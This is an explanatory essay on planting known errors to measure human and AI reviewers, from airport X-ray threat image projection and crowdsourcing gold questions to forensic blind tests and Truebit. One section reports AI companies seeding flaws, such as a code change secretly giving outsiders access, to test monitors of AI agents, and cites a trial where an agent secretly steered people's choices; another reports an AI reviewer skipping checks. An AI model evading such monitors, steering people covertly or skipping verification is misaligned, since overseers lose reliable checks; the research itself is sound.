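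In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when rarer targets carried higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. A bonus for finding rare errors may therefore not fully make up for their rarity.

The usual formula for d′ could also underestimate the number of extra false alarms, because it assumes that the evidence varies equally among cases with and without a target. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites several studies of X-ray search in which the evidence varied only about 0.6 times as much among harmless bags as among bags with a threat. If the same were true of recommendations, and Reviewer C in the invented caseload raised their hit rate from 60% to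 80% only by becoming more willing to object, there would be about 470 wrongful overrides, compared with 195 under the usual assumption.

### How precise one screener's score is

If a screener detects 80 of 100 projected threats, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the screener's true hit rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. At a projection rate of 2.9%, a screener sees 100 projected threats only after about 3,450 bags.

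The range is wide enough that an airport could misjudge individual screeners. If a hypothetical airport required screeners to detect at least 75 of 100 threats, a screener with a true hit rate of 80% would fail about 9% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 70% would pass about 16% of the time.

Scores can also fail to separate good screeners from weaker ones when most screeners score about the same. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Hofer and Schwaninger split TIP results into odd and even days and checked whether the same screeners did well on both. Reliability was above 0.7 for checked baggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage, where most screeners had such high hit rates that their scores differed little. The researchers recommended pooling results over longer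 periods and using a large library of representative threats.

Their study did not directly consider how many threats each screener had seen. Buser and colleagues did this with the data from their airport, which covered 728 screeners. They divided each person's results at random into two halves, calculated how closely the halves agreed and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. Reliability rose with the number of threats almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

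$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here r is the reliability of a test and r_k is the reliability of a test k times as long. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires nearly four times as many threats.

| Projected threats needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

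Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 sufficient for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average screener saw 345 projected threats in six months, which is usually enough for 0.8, but no screener saw enough for 0.9 in the last half-year.

The requirement doubled because screeners' scores improved. As the average hit rate approached 90%, differences between screeners shrank faster than random error. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average gets that high. Other employers would face the same problem if they planted errors that were easy to catch. An employer who planted errors in 5% of cases would need about 4,300 cases per reviewer to reach a reliability of 0.8 if reviewers varied as much as these screeners,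 and more if almost everyone caught the planted errors.

### Whether high scorers also find real threats

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-generated images. The best check is a covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the TIP scores of the screeners involved. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Those with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of finding it, after adjustment for the type of item, the difficulty of the test and other conditions. If one screener had a 79% chance of finding the item, a screener who scored one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 85%.

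This is good evidence that TIP scores help predict real detection, though it comes from a single airport. The scores also overstate real detection, since screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items. Earlier results were mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

In late 1998 and early 1999, a small FAA study in Reno compared how well the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst found physical test objects. A member of the testing team said that one of the low scorers did exceptionally well, and alleged that a manager had ordered that screener's results removed. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2002), the US Transportation Department's watchdog, found no evidence of this, but it criticized the study because the TIP scores came from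 the screening company and dated from well before the tests. It had more confidence in a laboratory evaluation from 2000, which supported TIP as an additional measure of detection.

Screeners have told researchers that they recognize some projected threats because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, interviewed nine screeners and then had 51 others rate 600 images from an airport. The raters judged that 24% of the images contained visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They considered the scenario unrealistic in 26% of images, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of images. These problems were far more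 common among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside bags (8%).

To find out how much the flaws matter, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*) showed the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Threats at an odd angle were easier to detect, but threats that passed through other objects were not, perhaps because people notice this flaw only after finding the threat. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

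The many uncluttered bags distorted the scores more than the flaws did. When the researchers left out images of these bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Airports could project more threats into cluttered bags, which would make the threats harder to find and more realistic.

These estimates rest on correlations between features of the images, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about cause and effect. They also describe how screeners behave now, and people whose pay depended on spotting projected threats would have more reason to learn how to tell them from real ones. Cormier and Fobes' plan included a check for this, which compared how often operators called a bag suspect after a planted false alarm and after a natural one. If the rates differed, operators could probably tell which alarms were planted.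 An employer who seeds both sound and faulty recommendations could likewise compare how workers respond to the planted sound ones and to the system's own sound ones.

### Whether TIP improves detection

TIP could measure screeners' skill well without improving it. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates for projected threats rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell why. Screeners may have improved through experience or training, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Every screener worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group to show whether TIP caused the increase.

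Studies of time at the screen also suggest that TIP does not keep people fully alert. CASRA describes a checkpoint study in which detection of projected threats fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high. In a four-month field study at a European airport, Buser let screeners work in a remote room for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over the session only when they had to examine many images per minute. In the laboratory, screeners performed steadily for a full hour, and a ten-minute break every 20 minutes made no difference. Buser concludes that sessions could last 30 to 40 minutes, compared with the EU limit of 20. The airport results suggest that employers in other industries may not be able to make up for an excessive pace by seeding cases.

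The staff time spent on inserted test cases could also be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among breast images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The evidence is weakest for real threats. The FAA's covert testers, the Red Team, found high failure rates throughout the unit's existence, and the DOT Office of Inspector General saw no sustained improvement. These results are weak evidence about TIP, which reached airports only toward the end of that period and was often badly run. Later results are just as hard to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, but covert tests measure more than a person's ability to read an X-ray image. Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, attributed failures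 in his office's tests to technology and procedures as well as human error. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has run US screening since the attacks of September 2001, keeps its covert-test results secret, and GAO (2019), the audit office of Congress, left them out of its public report.

A convincing trial would switch TIP on at randomly chosen checkpoints and off at others, then compare covert test results. Buser and colleagues' correlation cannot replace such a trial, because skilled screeners would do well on both projected and real threats even if they had learned nothing from TIP.

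TIP could do some harm, because a screener who flags a bag and is told that it contains no fictional threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues see this as a danger where screeners encounter threats only through TIP, and recommend frequent covert tests to remind them that a threat can be real. A reviewer who learned that a suspicious recommendation was not a seeded case could make the same mistake.

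### When scores have consequences

European rules set consequences for low scores. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed requirements for aviation security, including threat image projection (TIP). At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

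Mead (2001), in *Deployment and Use of Security Technology*, told Congress that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would rely on Threat Image Projection (TIP) to measure individual screeners' performance and to certify the private companies that employed them. The FAA had not yet decided what share of threats a screener should detect. It is unclear whether US screeners' pay has ever depended on TIP scores.

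A reward based only on the hit rate has the same flaw as a bonus for seeded errors alone. A screener can raise it by flagging more bags, which burdens passengers and the colleagues who have to search the extra bags.

Early versions of TIP projected threats at fixed intervals, so screeners could predict when the next would appear. Some images appeared when there was no bag in the machine, and some threats were larger than the bags they were shown in. Better software largely solved these problems, but staff could still tamper with the test by changing its settings.

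In 1999, auditors from the Transportation Department visited airports that used the CTX 5500, a successor to the CTX 5000. *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (Stefani, 1999) describes two airports where operators had learned passwords meant for supervisors and managers. At one of them, operators had switched off threat image projection (TIP) or changed its settings several times. Once, they replaced a varying interval that averaged 50 bags with a fixed interval of three, so they knew exactly when to expect a fictional bomb. The FAA had given no instructions on how often threats should appear, so the manufacturer's engineers or the screening companies chose the rate. The auditors found one machine set to project a threat every eight bags, give or take two, and warned that such short intervals could let operators anticipate the threats.

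Stefani advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data until it had proper controls, and the agency agreed. The FAA also assured the auditors that airline and screening company staff could not change the settings. Two days later, the auditors returned to one of the airports and met an airline employee who had already changed them.

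## Planted errors in other kinds of review

Unlike a screener who overlooks a projected bomb, a reviewer who misses a planted error has accepted a false recommendation from their own employer, and the resulting decision may already be on its way to a patient or a customer. The employer therefore needs planted errors that resemble the system's own, correct answers that nobody can reasonably dispute, and a way to withdraw each error before anyone acts on it.

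### How to construct a wrong recommendation

An employer can alter a correct recommendation, for example by moving the box a program has drawn around an object in a photograph, or replay one of the system's past mistakes. Replays are harder to recognize as tests and, as Yin and colleagues point out, preserve the natural mix of ways the system fails.

However, a stock of past mistakes contains only those that someone noticed. Reviewer C in the invented caseload misses 80 of the 200 wrong recommendations, and those 80 enter the stock only if someone re-examines the cases C accepted. The missed errors are probably harder to spot, so replays are likely to make reviewers look better than they are. Replays also go out of date when a new version of the system stops making the old mistakes.

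Data-labeling companies have tried to combine the two methods. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a 2011 proposal by Oleson and colleagues to generate test items automatically by altering data that people had already labeled, using manual audits to decide what kinds of changes to make. An employer could similarly study the system's known mistakes and plant the same kinds in new cases.

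The right answer must be certain, because otherwise the employer may penalize a reviewer for a defensible decision. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which covers people who compare language models' responses, recommends testing them only on questions whose answers are highly certain. This makes the score fairer, but a reviewer who does well on clear-cut errors may still do badly on borderline ones.

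Withdrawing the planted errors that reviewers miss is important even when few cases are planted. Suppose an employer plants errors in 500 of the 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 80% of all errors. The other 9,500 cases contain about 190 real errors, so the reviewers miss about 38 real errors and 100 planted ones. If the software failed to withdraw those 100, the test would cause more wrong decisions to take effect than the system's own errors would.

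Closed cases avoid this danger because nobody will act on the new decision. In a live case, the software has to hold back the reviewer's answer, restore the system's real recommendation and ask the reviewer to judge again. Threat image projection (TIP) works similarly. The second judgment takes time, and in urgent work such as emergency medicine even a short delay could be unacceptable.

### How workers can find gold questions

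Companies that pay people online to label data have long relied on "gold" questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers that the company already knows. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of one platform, Figure Eight. A new worker first answered ten gold questions and then received pages that each had nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. Workers had to get at least 70% of their gold questions right to remain trusted.

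A good set of gold questions is cheap to make, seldom repeats, has unambiguous answers, spreads those answers evenly among the options and looks like the rest of the work. Low cost conflicts with the other requirements, since a cheap set is small and its questions come up often. Checco and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this repetition. A browser add-on turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often workers have met the same question or a very similar one, because questions that come up unusually often are probably gold.

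Gold questions can appear much more often than ordinary ones. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 gold questions. No worker may see the same gold question twice, so each can complete at most nine pages after the initial test. The average gold question then appears at least 14 times, compared with three times for an ordinary one. Automatically generating variations of a gold question does not solve the problem, because similar questions have similar codes.

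Checco and colleagues tested the attack on records from two real jobs in which workers had classified political texts. They simulated workers who all shared their codes and thought only about questions that the add-on flagged as probably gold. In the larger job, with 76,183 answers from 230 workers, the simulated workers took about half the original time, and their accuracy on gold questions fell by only about 4%. In the smaller job, they needed about a fifth of the original time when there were few gold questions or few answers per ordinary question. Average accuracy did not fall below 70% in either job. The company would have seen acceptable scores while paying for careless answers to most of the other questions.

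The attack needs wide participation. If only a tenth of the workers had shared their codes, they would have saved almost no time. When Checco and colleagues gave real workers the flags, the workers spent longer on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose. The simulation therefore shows what determined workers could do rather than how most workers would behave.

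Planted cases may be easier to spot in a small office than on a large online platform, because reviewers can compare notes in person, such as over lunch, rather than through software. An employer can guard against this by never giving the same planted case to two people who work together, but it then has to prepare many more cases.

Tests can also be useful without secrecy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) examined openly marked gold questions in labeling tasks, such as marking objects in images, where workers can choose how much care to take. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality significantly higher than either kind of testing alone. Warnings and bonuses based on the results improved quality further. But openly marked tests cannot measure how carefully someone works on unmarked cases.

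### Invented cases in forensic laboratories

Analysts in crime laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center's quality division instead prepares evidence with known answers and submits it as if it came from a real case. The program covers drugs, firearms, fingerprints and several other kinds of evidence. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 planted samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts discovered that 51 were tests.

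That is a discovery rate of less than 6%, although some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report. Keeping the tests secret took a lot of work, because the quality division had to study and imitate the way each section receives its evidence. A fictional crime needs physical evidence and plausible paperwork, whereas showing a planted X-ray image again takes almost no work.

Houston's tests cover the work of the whole laboratory, and most of them involve no machine recommendation. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested reliance on a machine directly in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. When an examiner searches a fingerprint database, the software lists candidates with the most similar prints first. The researchers varied the true match's position in these lists and gave 3,680 lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal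 casework.

The true match's position in the computer's ranked list affected how often fingerprint examiners wrongly rejected it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared further down. The prints had not changed, so the ranking must have influenced the examiners. This is stronger evidence than a high or low score alone, because it compares how experts treat the same kind of evidence under different machine suggestions. An employer could make the same comparison by showing some reviewers a case with a correct recommendation and others the same case with a wrong one.

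### Whether planted failures teach people to check

A planted error might also make reviewers more careful in future. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, one group received wrong diagnoses, while the other learned only that the software might fail. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

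Participants who had experienced failures checked more than those who had only heard about them, but not enough to verify every diagnosis. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it had usually checked little. With 24 participants, the experiment could not establish how many wrong decisions the training would prevent, or how long its effect would last.

Some employers have to repeat such training. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite US rules that require licensed nuclear reactor operators to practice specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and to pass an annual operating test. The operators know they are training and have time set aside for it.

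Companies use a much cheaper version against phishing, which is email that tricks people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. They send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, to different kinds of lessons or to none, and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months.

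On average, employees who were assigned lessons fell for the fake emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who were not. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. Employees who completed interactive lessons did better later, but they chose to complete them and may already have been more careful. For some other types of lesson, employees who completed more were more likely to be fooled again.

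The study gives reason to doubt that a planted case teaches people much just because a lesson follows it. But even the group without lessons received the fake emails, so the study could not show whether the emails alone kept people alert. Employees also faced few consequences for clicking on a link, whereas a reviewer who loses a bonus for missing a planted error has a reason to check the next case, even if they learn nothing about how to find errors. The argument for planting errors in ordinary work therefore rests more on measurement and incentives than on teaching.

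### Truebit's prizes for forced errors

Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations on the Ethereum blockchain, pays its checkers mainly for finding planted errors. An anonymous "solver" performs a computation for a fee, and "verifiers" check the answer. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains that if verifiers earn money only when they find a mistake, and solvers seldom make one, nobody has a reason to check. An employer whose staff check a very accurate AI system has the same problem.

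For each task, the solver prepares both a correct and an incorrect solution. About once in every thousand tasks, the protocol requires the solver to publish the incorrect one. A verifier who reports this "forced error" wins a large jackpot. Verifiers cannot tell in advance which tasks contain forced errors, so they have a reason to check every task. A tax on the people who order computations funds the jackpots.

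Truebit can establish the right answer more easily than most employers can. If a verifier disputes a solution, a procedure repeatedly narrows the disagreement until one step of the computation remains, and the network checks that step. A verifier who raises a false alarm pays for the resources used to resolve it, which discourages people from challenging everything.

Because forced errors are so rare, the prizes must be very large. In the earlier example of a seeding bonus, an employer who planted errors in 5% of cases had to pay 16 for each one caught. At Truebit's rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be 800. The average cost would still be 0.64 per case for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. But for the reviewer who values a payment at its square root, the bonus would have to be 640,000, and the average cost would rise from 10.24 to 512 per case. A verifier who checked 1,000 tasks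 would also have a 37% chance of seeing no forced errors. Such a scheme may suit investors who run software on thousands of tasks, but it would hardly suit an employee who needs a steady income.

Large prizes also attract fraud. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* calls forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel". A solver who knows that an error was forced could tell a friend, who would collect the jackpot without checking anything. The same could happen in an office if the person who plants the errors is friendly with a reviewer.

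*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors and jackpots with a scheme in which several solvers each submit a proof that they performed the whole computation independently. Each proof would be based on a secret, so that solvers could not copy one another. The scheme would pay solvers for demonstrable work instead of rare discoveries. It relies on a computer's ability to record every step of a calculation, but a person reading a loan application leaves no such record of their thoughts.

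### Seeded flaws in AI companies

AI companies may have more recommendations to check than any other organizations, since AI agents now write most of their code. In November 2026, the safety organization Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to measure how well the companies' checks work. The paper suggests planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change that secretly gives outsiders access. The companies would then report the share of planted flaws that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers caught.

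Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors "has yet been run or publicly shared". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

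A single detection rate for the whole process would be a poor measure of the human readers. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. A planted flaw could escape because the monitor missed it, the filter discarded it or the reader did not notice it. The first two are likely to cause most of the misses, because so few records reach a reader. To measure the readers separately, the company would have to plant some flaws among the records they read. If it planted flaws in 5% of the 50 records read each week, it would need 40 weeks to collect 100 results for the entire team.

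Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a new model, and counting how many the people override. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. Major company decisions are too rare and varied for a precise score, but a single flawed proposal that received every required signature would be informative.

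### How many planted cases a fair measurement needs

Gan and Gan describe how an organization could use planted errors to measure its reviewers' ability. The organization first defines the kind of error reviewers must detect and the information they will have. It then gives the reviewers new cases whose answers independent experts have settled, some with an error and some without. The reviewers judge some cases with their usual automated checking tool and others without it. The organization records hits and false alarms and calculates the sensitivity index d′.

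A reviewer who detects half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases has a d′ of 1.645. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.25, so the true value probably lies between about 1.15 and 2.14, a range that covers quite different levels of skill. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few false alarms.

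Reviewers B and C in the invented caseload raise false alarms even less often. In 100 sound cases, B would raise about two on average and C fewer than one, so chance could easily hide the difference. In 400, B would raise about seven and C about two. Telling them apart therefore takes several hundred sound cases, which are easy to find when the system is right 98% of the time.

The comparison with and without the tool can also reveal whether people rely on it too much. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ add up if the person and the tool contribute independent evidence and the person uses both fully. In one of their simulated examples, a reviewer has a d′ of 1.645 alone, and the tool has a d′ of 2.5. Together they should reach

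$$\sqrt{1.645^2 + 2.5^2} = 2.99$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this means detecting 91% of errors instead of 50%. If reviewers using the tool score well below the predicted value, they may be deferring to it or noticing only what it already shows. The calculation applies to tools that give a graded score. A pass/fail tool supplies less information, so even a reviewer who uses it well will probably score below the prediction.

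Gan and Gan recommend repeating the tests because people may lose skills they no longer practice. They cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than a loss of skill may have caused the decline. A repeated test with planted errors would show more directly whether the doctors' ability had changed.

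### AI reviewers that check everything or nothing

The reviewer can also be an AI system. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 short business briefs to check. Each contained nine figures about three companies, taken from financial reports published after the model's training. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits. The model could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and Lijo measured its effort by the number of lookups.

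When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, detection rose from 0% with none to 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. The instructions valued each lookup at 3 minutes and each undetected error at 600 minutes, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer almost always checked either every line or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, about three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

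In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewing model that the rate was 3%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate for the same briefs, no errors remained. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The model corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all of the failures came from not checking.

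These results suggest how planted errors could affect such a reviewer, though Lijo did not test this. Suppose the system's real error rate is 2% and the employer plants errors in 5% of briefs. The overall rate is then about 6.9%, above the 4.5% at which full checking becomes worthwhile. If the instructions stated this rate and treated a missed planted error as seriously as a real one, the reviewer would probably check most briefs completely. The experiment covers only one model that was told the exact cost of errors and lookups, so it is weak evidence about people, who seldom know either number.

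### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Lijo's results depended strongly on the type of planted error. When the number of lookups ranged from one to nine, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure came from another company, and between 44% and 67% of each of the other types. The errors in the first group left the same number twice in the brief. An employer who planted only that type would greatly overestimate how well the reviewer catches errors. Similarly, 1.8% of the hospital staff clicked on a fake request to update their password, but 30.8% clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy.

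Even a varied set of planted errors covers only the types that someone thought of. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio that can expose this problem, which is the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If C misses 40% of real errors but only 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 2, and either the planted errors are too easy or C has the same blind spots as the system. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, keeping the test cases secret, and changing them regularly.

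Lijo wanted to make a similar comparison but could not, because the model that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts. As a system makes fewer errors, it becomes harder to check whether planted errors resemble its real ones.

Gan and Gan's model also shows how much a reviewer scored only on planted errors could raise that score by flagging more cases. The reviewer who detects 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect 79% if that rate rose to 20%. In a caseload with 9,800 correct recommendations, this would mean about 1,470 more wrongful overrides. Planting sound cases as well reveals the extra false alarms, and charging for them, as Truebit does, removes the incentive to flag more cases.

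### What covert tests do to trust

Employees may resent a test when they discover that their employer deceived them. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its employees a simulated phishing email that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and it apologized after a public outcry. The false promise made the test realistic, since criminals also exploit people's hopes for money, but it also made the test cruel.

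Reviewers who never agreed to a test may react more strongly. In 2021, maintainers of the Linux operating system learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would catch them. The maintainers barred the university from contributing, and volunteers spent time re-examining its members' earlier changes, most of which were honest.

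Checco and colleagues argue that online platforms should base quality control more on trust and less on surveillance. They see the tool that exposes gold questions partly as a way to give workers some power over companies that can reject their work. Employers who want cooperation can at least tell reviewers that some cases are tests, explain how the scores will be used and let reviewers contest an answer. Being open about the program need not weaken the incentive, because reviewers in Yin and colleagues' model respond to the bonus only if they know how often the employer plants errors.

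## Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation

A planted error shows whether a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation, but not why they miss one. Some reviewers never notice the problem, while others notice it and then defer to the system. An employer can tell the two cases apart by asking for a blind first judgment, which the reviewer records before seeing the recommendation.

The software first shows the reviewer the case without the recommendation. The reviewer enters a decision and a level of confidence, such as 70%, and the software locks both. The reviewer then sees the recommendation and enters a final decision. The software logs both decisions, the recommendation and the time the reviewer spent on each step.

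### What the log reveals

Most systems show the recommendation first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials see the rating before they confirm or change it, so the record doesn't show how often they would have reached the same rating on their own.

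The next table shows what a two-step log could contain for Reviewer C in the invented caseload. C's totals are unchanged (120 correct overrides, 40 wrongful overrides and 80 missed errors), but the first judgments are hypothetical.

| Recommendation | First judgment | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accept | 9,260 | C agreed independently |
| Right | Wrong | Accept | 500 | The system rightly persuaded C |
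| Right | Wrong | Override | 40 | C wrongly held firm |
| Wrong | Right | Override | 120 | C rightly held firm |
| Wrong | Right | Accept | 30 | The system wrongly persuaded C |
| Wrong | Wrong | Accept | 50 | C and the system made the same mistake |

An ordinary log would record only 9,840 acceptances and 160 overrides. The two-step log also separates the 80 missed errors by cause. In 30 of them, C first judged the case correctly and then accepted the system's wrong recommendation, which a bonus or a more supportive manager might prevent. In the other 50, C made the same mistake as the system, so being more willing to object would not have helped.

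The log also shows that C switched to the system's recommendation 530 times, and 500 of those switches were improvements. A rule discouraging C from changing first answers would therefore do far more harm than good.

The employer still needs ground truth to sort the changes into good and bad ones, but only for the 690 cases that began with a disagreement. In a yes-or-no case, a reviewer and a system that disagree cannot both be right. This check misses the 50 shared errors, which are among the 9,310 cases where C and the system agreed from the start.

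### Precedents in radiology and forensics

Radiologists have used a similar sequence since the late 1990s, when computer-aided detection came into use for mammograms. The software marks possible cancers, and its makers intended it as a second reader. The radiologist was supposed to read the images unaided, then turn on the marks and look again at those spots. Radiologists were also instructed not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it. The marks could therefore only add findings, which guards against missed cancers and leads to more false alarms. But unless the software saves the first reading, this sequence depends on the radiologist's self-discipline and leaves no record of what changed.

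Forensic scientists call their version sequential unmasking. In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed that DNA analysts record their interpretation of a crime scene sample before they learn the suspect's DNA profile. An analyst who already knows the profile may interpret an unclear sample as matching it. Later versions let examiners revise their first analysis if they document the change.

Fingerprint databases need a different solution, because no examiner can search millions of prints without a computer. Dror and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed that a candidate's position in the computer's list influenced examiners' conclusions. A laboratory could have examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before the search, and it could shuffle the list before they see it. Examiners would still benefit from the computer's search but would not know which candidate it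 ranked first.

### Whether a first judgment protects the final one

In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal so that they could replace it. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its advice did better than those who saw the advice first, though many still followed it. They called such designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think before relying on the AI. But the study combined the results for several such designs, including explanations on request, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People who made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate, but only by a small margin.

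People may make a sound judgment and then abandon it after seeing wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues designed an experiment that can detect this. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and an assessment of each defendant's guilt, supposedly from an AI system. The assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it.

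In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43.2% of them entered the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced the same pattern. After seeing the wrong advice, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

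Participants in the first experiment could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's wrong advice mostly moved people from the correct answer to "medium", and few adopted the AI's answer outright. Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the advice, 32 ended with the correct answer, 32 with "medium" and 10 with the AI's answer.

A first judgment can therefore be worth recording even if it does not protect the final one, because someone else can act on it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and giving an independent person or committee the last word when the two differ. Under full blinding, the strictest form, the reviewer never sees the recommendation. For Reviewer C, a third person would have to settle 690 disagreements. If that person were always right, only the 50 shared errors would remain, and 99.5% of the final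 decisions would be right instead of 98.8%.

Professionals may react to late advice in the opposite way from these volunteers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight recorded their own first. After seeing the AI's findings, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

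| | AI shown from the start | Own findings first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Final answers that were right | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

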